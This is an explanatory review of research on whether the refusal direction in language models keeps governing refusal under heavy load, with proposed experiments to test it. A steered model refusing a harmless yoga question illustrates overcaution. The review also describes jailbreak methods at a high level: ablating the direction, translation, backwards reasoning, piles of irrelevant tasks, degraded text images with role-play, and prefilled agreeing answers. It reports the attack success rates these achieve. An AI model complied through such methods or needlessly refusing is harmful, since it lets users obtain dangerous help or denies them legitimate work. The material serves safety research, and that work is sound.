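# Do safety mechanisms inside language models keep working under heavy cognitive load?

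## What is a refusal direction, and what does it mean for it to be causally effective?

Companies train chat language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model between prompt and answer, have found internal signals linked to these refusals that they can measure, delete or amplify. The best known is the refusal direction. Many models stop refusing harmful requests when researchers delete it, and the same models refuse harmless requests when researchers add it.

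Most of these experiments used short prompts with one plain request. Models in everyday use also reason at length before they answer, read very long documents and receive prompts full of worked examples. The term load covers any added demand of this kind, whether or not the model has run out of some capacity. A signal that governs refusal on a one-line request may not govern it under load. To investigate this, we need to know what the signal is and what evidence would show that it governs refusal.

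### From tokens to a refusal

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates its answer one token at a time. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often between 20 and 80, and each layer computes an update from it and adds that update to it. The running total at each token position is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation, which we write as h.

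Attention heads and small feed-forward networks do the adding. A feed-forward network works on one position at a time. An attention head moves information between positions by dividing a fixed total weight among the current and earlier tokens, then copying in a weighted mix of information from them. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process. The harmful words in a request come before the answer, so attention has to carry whatever the model has computed about the harm to the position where the answer begins.

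Developers teach models to refuse mostly late in training, by using example conversations in which the assistant declines or by rewarding answers that human or automated judges prefer. They also wrap each conversation in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. A few of these marker tokens fall between the end of the request and the first word of the answer. They are a natural place to look for a decision to refuse, because the model has read the whole request by then but hasn't started its answer.

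### From two averages to a direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked there. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations at a given layer and marker position, and took the difference between the two averages:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

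r̂ = r / ‖r‖

The vector r̂ is r scaled to length one. Subtracting one average from the other cancels what the two sets have in common on average, such as the template and the fact that both are requests, and keeps what differs. This difference includes more than refusal, because harmful requests also differ from harmless ones in topic and vocabulary, and the averages alone cannot separate these from refusal.

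With the direction in hand, three operations are possible. The projection r̂·h measures how far an activation extends along the direction; this number is the refusal component. Ablation removes that component and leaves everything at right angles to it alone:

h′ = h − (r̂·h)r̂

Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αr

Some papers steer with r̂ in place of r, so their values of α are in different units and readers cannot compare them directly.

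Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the harmful average is (6, 5) and the harmless average is (3, 1). Then r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A new request produces h = (5, 2). Its refusal component is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6, which lies between the harmless average's component (2.6) and the harmful average's (7.6). Ablation subtracts 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.76, 3.68) from h and leaves (2.24, −1.68), whose refusal component is 0.6 × 2.24 − 0.8 × 1.68 = 0. Steering with α = 1 adds r to h and gives (8, 6), whose refusal component is 9.6.

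Both resulting activations are unusual. The ablated one has a component of zero, compared with 2.6 for a typical harmless request, and the steered one has a component that exceeds the harmful average. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), the blog post that previewed the paper, describes a gentler version of steering that sets the component to its average value on harmful prompts, which is 7.6 in the example regardless of the starting value.

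### The experiments of Arditi and colleagues

The team had first tried to trace a refusal circuit through individual attention heads and neurons, but found only a rough outline. They then tested a simpler hypothesis, that many kinds of harmful request activate one intermediate feature, which triggers refusal. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal, and injecting it should cause refusal.

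They tested this on 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The two averages yield a candidate direction for every layer and marker position. They scored the candidates on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, and kept the one whose ablation most reduced the odds that an answer would open with a typical refusal word. A candidate also had to induce refusal when added, and leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions nearly unchanged when ablated. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might encode little more than the word "I" at the start of "I cannot". In Llama-3 8B, the selected direction came from layer 12 of 32. The selection used only short prompts, so it does not favour directions that also work elsewhere.

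In their main test, Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and token position while the models answered 100 harmful instructions. They scored the answers with a list of stock refusal phrases and a separate classifier that labels text safe or unsafe. The unmodified models refused nearly everything. Ablating the direction lowered refusal rates and led to unsafe answers. In the opposite test, they added r at a single layer while the models answered 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

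The ablation had only small side effects, so the models had not simply broken down. The team built the ablation into the weights, which is mathematically equivalent to ablating the direction as the model runs, and ran standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Average losses were under 1%, with a few larger exceptions such as Qwen 7B on school mathematics. Only scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to popular misconceptions, fell in every model, by 1.0 to 5.9 points.

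One set of results is less clear-cut and matters a good deal for the question of load. The team measured the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests a model complies with, as scored by a judge) on 159 requests, with and without the model's default system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation).

| Model | Unmodified, default system prompt | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
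|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama-2's default system prompt asks for safe and ethical answers. With this prompt, the Llama-2 models mostly did not comply even when the refusal direction was removed. The same prompt barely changed the compliance rate of the Qwen models (Qwen 7B went from 79.2% to 75.5%), so its wording alone does not explain the result. Across 12 system prompts, the compliance rate averaged 30.0% for Llama-2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% for Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. In at least some models, then, a few sentences of context can change how much refusal depends on the direction.

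Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm", "danger", or something with no simple name. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* adds that the team did not know how a model computes the direction from harmful text, or how the direction leads to the words of a refusal.

### Many directions, one control

Later work revised the claim that refusal depends on a *single* direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. The search required that adding more of a vector steadily raise the probability of refusal, and that ablating it make the model comply with harmful requests without changing how it responds to harmless ones. It found cones of such vectors with up to five perpendicular edges,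 in which every mixture of the edges with non-negative weights also works as a refusal direction.

Perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms. Later layers are non-linear, so deleting one direction can change the activations' component along another in those layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that are unaffected by each other's removal, and still found more than one.

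In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a refusal direction for each of 11 kinds of prompt that a model should decline or tends to decline. Some prompts were harmful, while others were incomplete, asked for things that a text model cannot do, or treated the model as a person. The cosine similarity between directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Repeated estimates within one category had a similarity of at least 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between categories.

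Yet steering with the different directions had much the same effect. The researchers chose 200 test prompts so that Gemma-2 9B initially refused half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. Steering along any of the directions raised refusals to 92–100% of the harmful prompts and 93–100% of the benign ones. The direction did change how the model refused, with the "treats the model as a person" direction producing refusals that cited the model's own nature and the safety direction producing refusals about harm. This difference was clearest in Gemma. In Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B, several non-safety directions also led mostly to talk of safety, and the direction from incomplete requests barely steered Qwen. Joad and colleagues trace the common effect to a shared core. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of more interpretable features, and found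 some features that recur across the categories and a larger number specific to one style or topic.

Far fewer directions removed refusal when ablated than induced it when added. On a pooled set of prompts that the models normally refuse, ablating a direction from one category flipped between 0% and 14.1% of refusals in Gemma, 14.1% and 39.1% in Llama, and 0.9% and 73.5% in Qwen. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories flipped 81.1%, 69.5% and 87.1%, respectively. The paper reports that ablating the safety direction makes safety refusals collapse, which fits poorly with that direction's low pooled scores of 1.8% to 14.1%. These results may differ from the 2024 results because Arditi and colleagues searched over layers and positions for the vector with the strongest effect under ablation, whereas the 11 directions share one location within each model.

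*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) tested how many dimensions are needed to control refusal by comparing interventions on one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. One dimension was enough to both induce and suppress refusals that come from safety training, and extra dimensions added little. Different extraction methods gave distinct directions that worked about equally well. When refusals came from an instruction to refuse everything, even five dimensions were not enough, and ablating the safety direction had little effect.

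That result helps explain the Llama-2 puzzle, since a written instruction seems able to produce refusal without going through the safety direction. It does not settle the puzzle, because when Wang and colleagues tried a narrower instruction to refuse harmful requests, removing the single direction still suppressed refusal. Both 2026 studies cover only small models, with 9 billion parameters or fewer.

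### What "causally effective" requires

Researchers often say that the refusal direction "mediates" refusal. This statement combines four claims: that the feature can be read from the activations, that it is strong when the model decides whether to refuse, that refusal requires it, and that it is sufficient to produce refusal. Each claim requires a different experiment, and load could undermine one without affecting the others.

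Reading a direction from a model's activations is the weakest evidence that the model uses it. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, but a probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that takes three digits i, j and k, stores i + j, i + j + k, and k, and copies the middle number to its output. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first slot, but changing that slot doesn't affect the output. In larger models, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates the features that a probe relies on from those that most affect the model's answer, and finds that only a subset consistently influences both the probe and the answer.

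A model may register harm while it reads a request but carry little of that signal to the position where its answer begins. Arditi and colleagues saw such a drop in Qwen 1.8B when they appended an adversarial suffix, a string that an algorithm had optimised to defeat refusal, to 128 harmful instructions. At the last token before the answer, the activations aligned with the refusal direction about as weakly as they do for harmless requests. With a random suffix of the same length, the alignment stayed high. The eight attention heads that normally write most strongly to the direction had shifted their attention from the instruction to the adversarial suffix. This evidence comes from one model and one suffix, and it shows only a correlation between weaker alignment and less refusal.

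Correlation alone can't show that a feature affects refusal, so researchers have to intervene on it. A feature is causally effective if changing it, with all else held fixed, changes whether the model refuses. Ablation and steering both test this. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, ablation suggests necessity only on a given distribution of inputs, and steering suggests sufficiency only in a given context. Both can also create activations that the model never produces by itself, such as the zero and the 9.6 in the two-dimensional example, so comparisons with control directions matter.

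A more specific objection to the claim that refusal *needs* the direction is that deleting a direction may not delete the information it carries. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted the direction that a probe had found, then trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case. This can happen when a network stores the same fact y twice, as h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy leaves (0, y). Performance then collapses if the rest of the network uses the first copy, even though the fact is still there, and survives if it uses the second, even though the network still depends on the fact. The effect of the deletion on performance therefore doesn't show whether the network depends on the fact itself.

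Jiang then deleted one direction after another until no linear probe beat chance. In one pretrained model, deleting a single direction had lowered accuracy by 0.02%, and the full erasure removed nearly all of it. The models were small and the tasks were things like counting brackets, so these results don't measure refusal, but the same reasoning applies to it. When Arditi and colleagues call their direction necessary, the safer reading is that removing it disrupts refusal on those prompts. And if ablation under load left refusal intact, that alone would not show that the model had stopped using harm-related information, because it might be using a second copy.

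Sufficiency is easier to demonstrate than necessity, and easier to overinterpret. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) steered models that answer questions about images and raised refusal in all 21 comparisons, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points. In the conditions with controls, steering along the refusal direction raised refusal by 4.9 to 11.9 points more than steering along random or shuffled-label directions. The paper still does not conclude that an unmodified model computes its uncertainty along that direction. Successful steering shows that the direction can be used to cause refusal, but leaves open whether the model normally uses it.

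When Joad and colleagues steered models by adding a refusal direction, the models refused nearly every request, harmful or not, so their accuracy on a balanced test stayed close to 50%. Adding the direction was enough to produce refusals, but it did not help the models identify the requests they should refuse, as a mechanism that protects users must also do.

### Three kinds of load

The evidence for causal effectiveness comes almost entirely from single requests and short answers, which Arditi and colleagues capped at 512 tokens. The most important departures from that setting are long reasoning, long context and many-shot prompts. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, sometimes thousands of tokens long, between the request and the answer, so a signal measured at the end of the prompt may no longer coincide with the model's decision to refuse or comply. In a long context, so much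 other text surrounds the request that the harmful words are a small share of what the attention heads can attend to. A many-shot prompt puts dozens or hundreds of example exchanges before the real request, giving the model a pattern to continue that may compete with the refusal signal even when that signal is intact.

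## What did the cognitive-overload jailbreak studies find, and how might load weaken safety?

The psychologist John Sweller introduced cognitive load theory in 1988 to explain how people learn. The theory starts from the limited capacity of working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. When a task exceeds that capacity, learning and reasoning suffer. Psychologists often measure load indirectly by giving people a second task at the same time, since performance on it falls as the first gets harder. They also distinguish intrinsic load, which comes from the difficulty of the task itself, from extraneous load, which comes from irrelevant material around it.

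Two research teams applied the theory to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Both proposed that a demanding prompt leaves a model with too little capacity to check whether a request is harmful.

### The attacks of 2023 and 2024

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Overload*, tested three kinds of load on ChatGPT and ten open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The attacks put harmful questions into languages other than English, replaced their telltale words with milder ones, or asked the model to reason backwards from an outcome to its causes. Backwards reasoning raised the attack success rate on 520 harmful requests from 0.0% to 88.3% for ChatGPT and from 0.2% to 43.5% for Llama-2 13B, but only from 0.0% to 5.0% for Llama-2 7B.

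In these rates, any answer without a stock refusal phrase counts as a successful jailbreak, even if it is confused or useless. As a partial check, the team used two models trained on human preferences to score ChatGPT's answers to the translated questions. The scores were about as low as those of known harmful answers.

The translation experiments included short conversations in which a harmless exchange came before the harmful question and the language changed in between. When the harmful question was in the less familiar language, models complied even more often than when the question was asked alone. When the harmless exchange was in that language and the harmful question was in English, they mostly refused. If switching languages had used up some general capacity, both kinds of conversation should have weakened refusal. The language of the harmful question seems to have mattered more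 than the switch.

Plain paraphrases of harmful requests didn't generally raise compliance, but paraphrases that removed the sensitive words did. Xu and colleagues infer that some models detect harmful requests mainly from surface words, which would be a narrower problem than overload.

Upadhayay, Behzadan and Karbasi (2024), in *Cognitive Overload Attack*, increased load in steps by requiring the model to complete more and more irrelevant tasks before answering a disguised harmful question. They first checked that the tasks interfered with ordinary work. On 100 harmless questions, judge models rated the answers lower as the load increased, and code for drawing an owl or a unicorn got worse until some models produced no working picture.

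The team then ran the attack on six models with 232 harmful questions. Either GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B judged the answers, and each of these two judged its own answers. The table gives the share of questions on which the attack succeeded at the lightest load and the cumulative share over all six loads.

| Model | Lightest load | All loads together |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.8% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60.3% | 89.2% |
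| GPT-4 | 49.6% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3 70B | 26.7% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 22.0% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.4% | 84.1% |

The apparently strong effect of load in the second column partly reflects the number of attempts. The team tried a heavier load only after a lighter one had failed, and it tried several rewordings of each question, so the total would rise even if load had no effect. For Claude 3 Opus, nearly all the successes came at the lightest load. The team also disguised the harmful question at every load level, so we can't tell how much the tasks added to the disguise.

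Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted all six original loads and was good at detecting the hidden questions. The team then changed both the tasks and the disguise by trial and error, and the revised attack succeeded on 53% of a separate set of 100 questions. The newer model may have resisted the original loads because it had more capacity to spare, which would fit the capacity explanation, or because it was better at detecting the hidden questions.

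These figures come from older models. Xu and colleagues also ran the translation attack on two OpenAI models from November 2023, which still complied with some harmful requests. The newest model in either study is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of either team's attacks on models from 2025 or 2026.

### Load in reasoning models

*Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea of cognitive overload to reasoning models. It compared short harmful prompts with one goal (low load) to long ones with several goals and redundant background (high load). DeepSeek-R1-14B refused 21.54% of the time under low load and 4.04% under high load. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the rates were 29.23% and 0.58%.

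The drops in refusal rate are large, but the two sets of prompts differ in length, number of goals and amount of irrelevant text, any of which might reduce refusals. The larger model also had the lower refusal rate under high load, which counts against a simple capacity explanation if larger models have more capacity. Both models refused less than a third of the low-load prompts, so their refusals were already unreliable at low load.

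### Why compliance can't locate the failure

These experiments examine only prompts and answers, so they can't distinguish between several internal failures that would change the answer in the same way. The model might never represent the request as harmful. It might represent the harm but lose that information before the answer begins. Activity along the refusal direction might be strong at that point but outweighed by a stronger push towards answering. Or it might be as strong as before but no longer affect the answer.

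It is also hard to tell which part of the prompt caused refusals to fall, because the attacks changed several things at once. A translated question may be harder to process, but it is also less like the examples from safety training. A long series of irrelevant tasks makes the prompt more demanding, but it also makes the prompt longer and gives the model a format to complete.

### Five explanations

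The **exhausted capacity** account holds that a demanding task uses up some limited resource, leaving too little for the safety check. Upadhayay and colleagues add that a model in this state falls back on knowledge from its original training, because using that knowledge takes less effort than applying safety rules. They did not measure this resource, and it isn't obvious what it would be. Every token passes through the same number of layers, however hard the task is. Unlike a person, a model can also attend to any earlier part of the prompt still in its context. More plausible limits are the fixed total of attention in each head, the room in the residual stream for separate signals, and the number of layers left once the model has worked out what the text means.

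Other work does find that added material can impair a model's reasoning. In *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, Adapala (2025) gave five models multi-step reasoning questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 85% correctly in the clean condition and did significantly worse as the share of irrelevant text grew. Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B scored 0% even in the clean condition, so load could not lower their scores. Adapala defines this kind of overload partly by the share of attention that goes to irrelevant text, which makes it hard to separate from dilution.

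In the **dilution** explanation, safety weakens because of the amount of surrounding text, regardless of its difficulty. Suppose an attention head gives each harmful token ten times the weight of an ordinary token. If a prompt contains 20 harmful tokens and 100 ordinary ones, the harmful tokens receive 200/300, or about 67%, of the head's attention. With 10,000 ordinary tokens, they receive 200/10,200, or about 2%. Real heads can learn to pick out harmful words more sharply than this, so measurements on long reasoning and long contexts are needed to show whether the refusal signal shrinks.

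**Input unlike the safety training data.** A model's safety training may have covered mostly plain requests in common languages and formats, while its general training covered far more. The model can then understand and answer a request in a format where it never learned to refuse. Upadhayay and colleagues mention this mismatch as part of the reason their attack works. The mismatch also fits the language-switching result, where refusal returned when the harmful question was in English.

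Instructions, a required format or earlier answers in a prompt can make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request. Refusal can then fail even if the model's internal signal of harm is as strong as ever, and many-shot prompts may work this way. Context can also make refusal more likely. When Xu and colleagues placed two examples of appropriate refusals before the backwards-reasoning prompt, the attack success rate against ChatGPT fell from 88.3% to 42.6%.

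A model that relies on surface words may **fail to infer that a disguised request is harmful**. The safety mechanism then fails because it never received the information it needs, not because anything overpowered it. The results with milder wording fit this explanation well.

The explanations differ in what they predict for experiments that change one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
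|---|---|
| Exhausted capacity | A hard task weakens refusal of a plain request more than an easy task of the same length does. |
| Dilution | Easy filler does as much damage as hard material of the same length, and repeating the request just before the answer restores refusal. |
| Input unlike the safety training data | A short, easy prompt in an unusual format also gets past refusal, and training on refusals in that format repairs it. |
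| Competing evidence | The refusal component stays high while the model complies, and the content of the surrounding text matters more than its amount. |
| Missed disguise | The disguise works without any added load, and refusal returns once the model has restated the request in plain words. |

More than one of these explanations may apply to the same prompt. For example, decoding a disguise takes computation, so a demanding task might make a model more likely to miss it. But the capacity explanation has to make a prediction that could fail. Adapala notes a long-standing complaint that cognitive load theory is hard to measure and can explain almost any result after the fact. The two refusal examples show how this could happen with language models. They lengthen the prompt, so if they had made refusal worse, they could have been counted as extra load. Because they helped, Xu and colleagues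 can compare them to the worked examples that reduce load for human students.

### A second task and forgotten instructions

If a demanding task uses up a shared resource, it should affect other things the model has to do besides refusing. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, tested this with formatting instructions, such as writing in capitals or ending with a set phrase. The study compares failures to follow them with lapses in human prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later. The models were o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3 70B. Mittal appended a second task to each prompt, either a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one or more arithmetic problems, or an article to summarise. Code checked whether the answer followed the instruction, so the results don't depend on a judge model.

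Without the second task, the models followed 86.1% to 89.3% of the instructions. The paper reports that a second task reduced compliance by 2–21%, although the drops in its main table range from 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points. When the second task was five arithmetic problems, every model's compliance fell to between 66.7% and 72.2%.

The interference went both ways, since adding a formatting instruction also lowered the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions by about 6 to 10 points. We would expect this if the two demands compete for something.

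Other results fit less well. Compliance did not fall steadily as arithmetic problems were added. DeepSeek followed 78.5% of the instructions with one problem, 84.4% with three and 72.2% with five, and Llama's compliance also rose and then fell. The kind of instruction also mattered a lot. With one arithmetic problem added, DeepSeek's compliance with instructions to end on a particular phrase fell by 50 percentage points. Compliance with instructions to avoid certain words did not fall in any model, and compliance with an instruction not to use commas did not fall in two of the three.

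Mittal's explanation is that a model can apply an avoidance rule at every token but must produce a closing phrase at one moment, hundreds of tokens after the instruction. A shortage of capacity could also contribute, but it doesn't predict that pattern on its own. The study has only six prompts for each type of instruction, so the contrast between types is more reliable than any single figure.

Compliance rose to between 90% and 100% when the instruction was made more prominent and a reminder was added at the end of the prompt. But the new prompts also dropped the original writing task, keeping only the formatting instruction and the second task. With one arithmetic problem, the average answer shrank from 624 tokens to 317. Because the experiment does not separate the effect of the reminder from that of the lighter workload, it does not establish that the instruction had lost influence while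 the model could still follow it.

Mittal's study shows that a second task can make models neglect an instruction that is still in the prompt, but not whether the same thing happens to refusal. If refusal works like an avoidance rule ("never help with this"), it should survive load. But it could equally well resemble the closing phrase and be neglected under load, because models usually refuse at one particular moment, when the answer begins, and a long chain of thought can push that moment far from the request. Mittal also did not test any harmful requests or look inside the models. A formatting rule is an instruction in the prompt, whereas refusal of harmful requests mostly comes from training, and steering experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse through different internal routes depending on whether a prompt instruction or training causes the refusal.

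### Degraded images and a separate safety check

Song, Han and colleagues (2026) tested refusal itself in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*. They rendered 770 harmful requests as images of text at different resolutions and gave them to ten models from 2025. Each request was placed inside a known role-play jailbreak. Three language models judged the answers, and human experts settled the 4.1% of cases where the judges disagreed.

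Models complied with harmful requests most often when the text in the image was degraded but readable. They complied less when it was clear and little when it was illegible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with none of the requests as ordinary text but with 42.9% at its most vulnerable image resolution, where it could still transcribe 92.0% of the characters correctly. GPT-4.1's compliance rose from 12.7% to 32.5%. Song and colleagues propose that reading a degraded image leaves the model too little capacity for the safety check.

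For two models they also ran the requests without the role-play jailbreak, which gives a rare view of load on a plain request.

| Model and request | Ordinary text | Clear image | Degraded image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, plain request | 0.0% | 3.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, with role-play | 31.4% | 35.1% | 67.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, plain request | 0.0% | 3.5% | 9.2% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, with role-play | 17.3% | 5.2% | 47.1% |

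Making the text harder to read also raised compliance with plain requests, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on the jailbreak. But the models still complied with only about one plain request in ten. Most of the compliance occurred when hard-to-read text was combined with a misleading context, so competing evidence may explain the effect as well as limited capacity.

The team then tried to remove the burden of reading with a prompt that told the model to transcribe the image, assess whether the text was harmful, and refuse if it was. On degraded images, the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-VL fell from about 67% to 4%. With the same prompt, the models refused none of 300 harmless document questions, so the prompt didn't simply make them refuse everything.

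The capacity explanation predicts this result because the model no longer has to read the image and judge the request in one step. The missed-disguise explanation also predicts it, because transcription turns the image into plain text. But the new prompt also included instructions for a safety check and a refusal, and the clear images suggest that these instructions mattered. Those images are easy to read, yet Qwen3-VL complied with 35.1% of them under the original prompt. If the new prompt had only removed the difficulty of reading, we might expect a rate near 35%, not 4%. A fairer test would compare a prompt for transcription alone with one for a safety check alone, but Song and colleagues report neither.

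The researchers tried to rule out two of the alternative explanations. Clear images produce more tokens than degraded ones, so they padded the degraded images until the counts matched. Qwen3-VL's attack success rate stayed at 69.4%, which suggests token count doesn't explain the difference. The result is also mild evidence against dilution, though blank padding may attract little attention.

Their evidence against unfamiliar input as an explanation is weaker. In a two-dimensional plot of the model's activations, degraded but readable images overlapped with clear ones, while illegible images formed separate clusters. This suggests that the model processed the readable degraded images as text, but it doesn't show that safety training had taught the model to refuse requests in that form.

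Song and colleagues also looked inside a model. They trained probes to tell harmful from harmless text at each layer, then applied them to images. The probes classified clear harmful images as harmful in early layers, but classified degraded ones as harmful only in later layers. This suggests that the model does detect the harm in degraded images, but the signal may arrive after the layers that normally turn it into a refusal. But the probes only read the activations. To find out whether the delay causes the model to comply, researchers would have to add the harm signal in the early layers and see whether the model refuses.

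## How can a safety feature be tested while the model is under load?

When a model refuses less under load, its refusal signal may have weakened, the model may respond less to that signal, or something else in the prompt may outweigh it. Researchers can tell these apart by intervening on the refusal direction with short prompts and again with the same requests under load, then comparing the effects.

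Such interventions are easy to misread without controls, and *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) provides several useful examples. Kwon studied an attack rather than load. The attacker makes the model's answer begin as if the model had already agreed to help. Most of the experiments used one small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, so the figures illustrate the method but don't predict what load would do.

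### Five measurements

Researchers first need plain harmful requests that the model refuses when they appear alone, and a loaded version of each that keeps the request's wording and adds no disguise. They extract the direction from one set of short prompts, tune the layer and steering strength on a second set, and report results only from a third. Wang and colleagues, for instance, chose their steering settings on a validation set before running the final test. Researchers who try dozens of settings on the test prompts will tend to report one that did well by chance.

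They keep the direction fixed and measure the refusal component as the load rises, for both harmful and harmless requests. The harmless requests matter because the component also depends on the text at the point of measurement. In Kwon's experiment, the projection onto a harm direction at the start of the answer was 2.80 normally and 0.22 under the attack. The low reading partly reflected the words at that position, because the projection fell even further, to −0.82, when Kwon made the answers to the same requests begin with an innocuous remark. If load lowers the component equally for harmful and harmless requests, the gap between them stays the same.

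The third measurement is ablation, with and without load. The fourth is to add the direction back under load, at several strengths. A natural amount to add is the amount lost under load, which is the average component on short harmful prompts minus the average under load. It helps to test the repair without load first, by removing the component and putting it back. If refusal doesn't return, the intervention is faulty.

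Finally, researchers extract the direction again under load and compare it with the original. The harmful and harmless averages must both come from loaded prompts, or the new direction will partly encode the difference between long and short prompts. Researchers should compare the vectors' lengths as well as the angle between them. If the new vector points the same way but is a quarter as long, the model still separates harmful from harmless requests along the same line, but less strongly.

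If the refusal direction computed under load differs from the one computed without it, the result is harder to interpret. Joad and colleagues' repeated estimates of the same direction agreed closely, so a much lower similarity between the loaded and unloaded directions would indicate a real change. But distinct directions can control refusal about equally well, so researchers should ablate and add both directions in both conditions. If the model answers most of the harmful requests under load, the loaded direction mostly captures how harmful requests differ from harmless ones when the model complies with both, and may have little to do with refusal.

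### An invented example

In an invented example, a model refuses 90% of harmful requests without load, and 10% once researchers ablate the refusal direction. Under load it refuses 30%, and ablation again lowers this to 10%. Adding the direction under load raises refusal from 30% to 85%.

Ablation lowers refusal by 80 points without load and by only 20 points under load. It would be easy to conclude that the model makes less use of the direction under load. But the effect of ablation depends on two things, how much signal there was to remove and how strongly the model responds to it. Let s be the refusal component in arbitrary units, and g the number of percentage points that each unit adds to the refusal rate:

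refusal rate (%) = 10 + g × s

Suppose that without load, the signal is s = 4 and the strength of the response to it is g = 20, which gives a refusal rate of 90%. If the rate is 30% under load, the signal may have shrunk (s = 1, g = 20) or the response may have weakened (s = 4, g = 5). Ablation sets s to zero, so refusal falls from 30% to 10% in both cases, and we can't distinguish them by the smaller ablation effect.

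Adding three units of signal can show whether load shrank the signal or weakened the model's response to it. If the signal shrank, the addition brings the total back to four units and refusal returns to 90%. If the response weakened, the total is seven units worth five percentage points each, and refusal reaches only 45%. Refusal reached 85%, which is much closer to the first prediction. The model therefore still responds to the signal almost as it does without load, and refusal fell because the signal shrank.

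This reasoning leaves out the possibility that something in the prompt pushes the model towards compliance. Suppose this push lowers the refusal rate by 60 percentage points, while the signal and the model's response to it stay normal. The refusal rate is again 30%, and adding three units of signal again raises it to 90%, even though no signal was missing.

| What load has done | Component under load | Refusal under load | After ablation | After adding 3 units |
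|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunk the signal | 1 | 30% | 10% | 90% |
| Weakened the response | 4 | 30% | 10% | 45% |
| Added a push to comply | 4 | 30% | 0% | 90% |

The component's level distinguishes the first row from the third, so researchers have to measure it as well as intervene on it. They can also raise the component to its normal level of four instead of adding a fixed amount. Refusal then returns to 90% if the signal had shrunk, and stays at 30% in the other two cases because the component was already at its normal level.

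The results would instead point to a broken response if the component stayed near four under load and adding the direction raised refusal only from 30% to 35%, at every strength that left the text coherent. The same addition would also need to make the model refuse harmless requests without load, to show that the intervention works. If a direction extracted under load did restore refusal, the better explanation would be that the signal had moved to a different direction.

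Real models respond nonlinearly, so testing a signal at only one strength can mislead. In Kwon's experiments, adding the harm direction at half strength restored no refusals. Full strength restored 48%, and 1.5 times that strength restored 74%. At double strength, the model stopped producing coherent text. A researcher who tried only the weakest or the strongest setting would have concluded that the model no longer responded to the signal.

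### Controls

Filler text could weaken refusal by drawing attention away from the request (dilution) or just by making the prompt longer. Researchers can test this by adding filler but blocking the attention heads from attending to it, which keeps the prompt the same length without diluting attention. If the model refuses when the filler is blocked but complies when it isn't, length alone is not the cause. Researchers can then vary the filler's content while keeping its length fixed to test whether the cause is dilution or what the filler says.

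Blocking attention is itself a disturbance, so it needs its own control. When Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the answer to the words that had induced agreement, refusal rose from 3% to 24%. When an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt was blocked, refusal was 1%, so the rise didn't come from disturbing attention in general.

Testing harmless requests under the same load shows whether an apparent repair just makes the model refuse everything. Kwon found that the risk of this depends on where the direction is added. Adding it only at the answer's positions made the model refuse 48% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones. Adding it at every position, including the request, raised those rates to 58% and 40%. In the second case, the model was misclassifying harmless requests as harmful.

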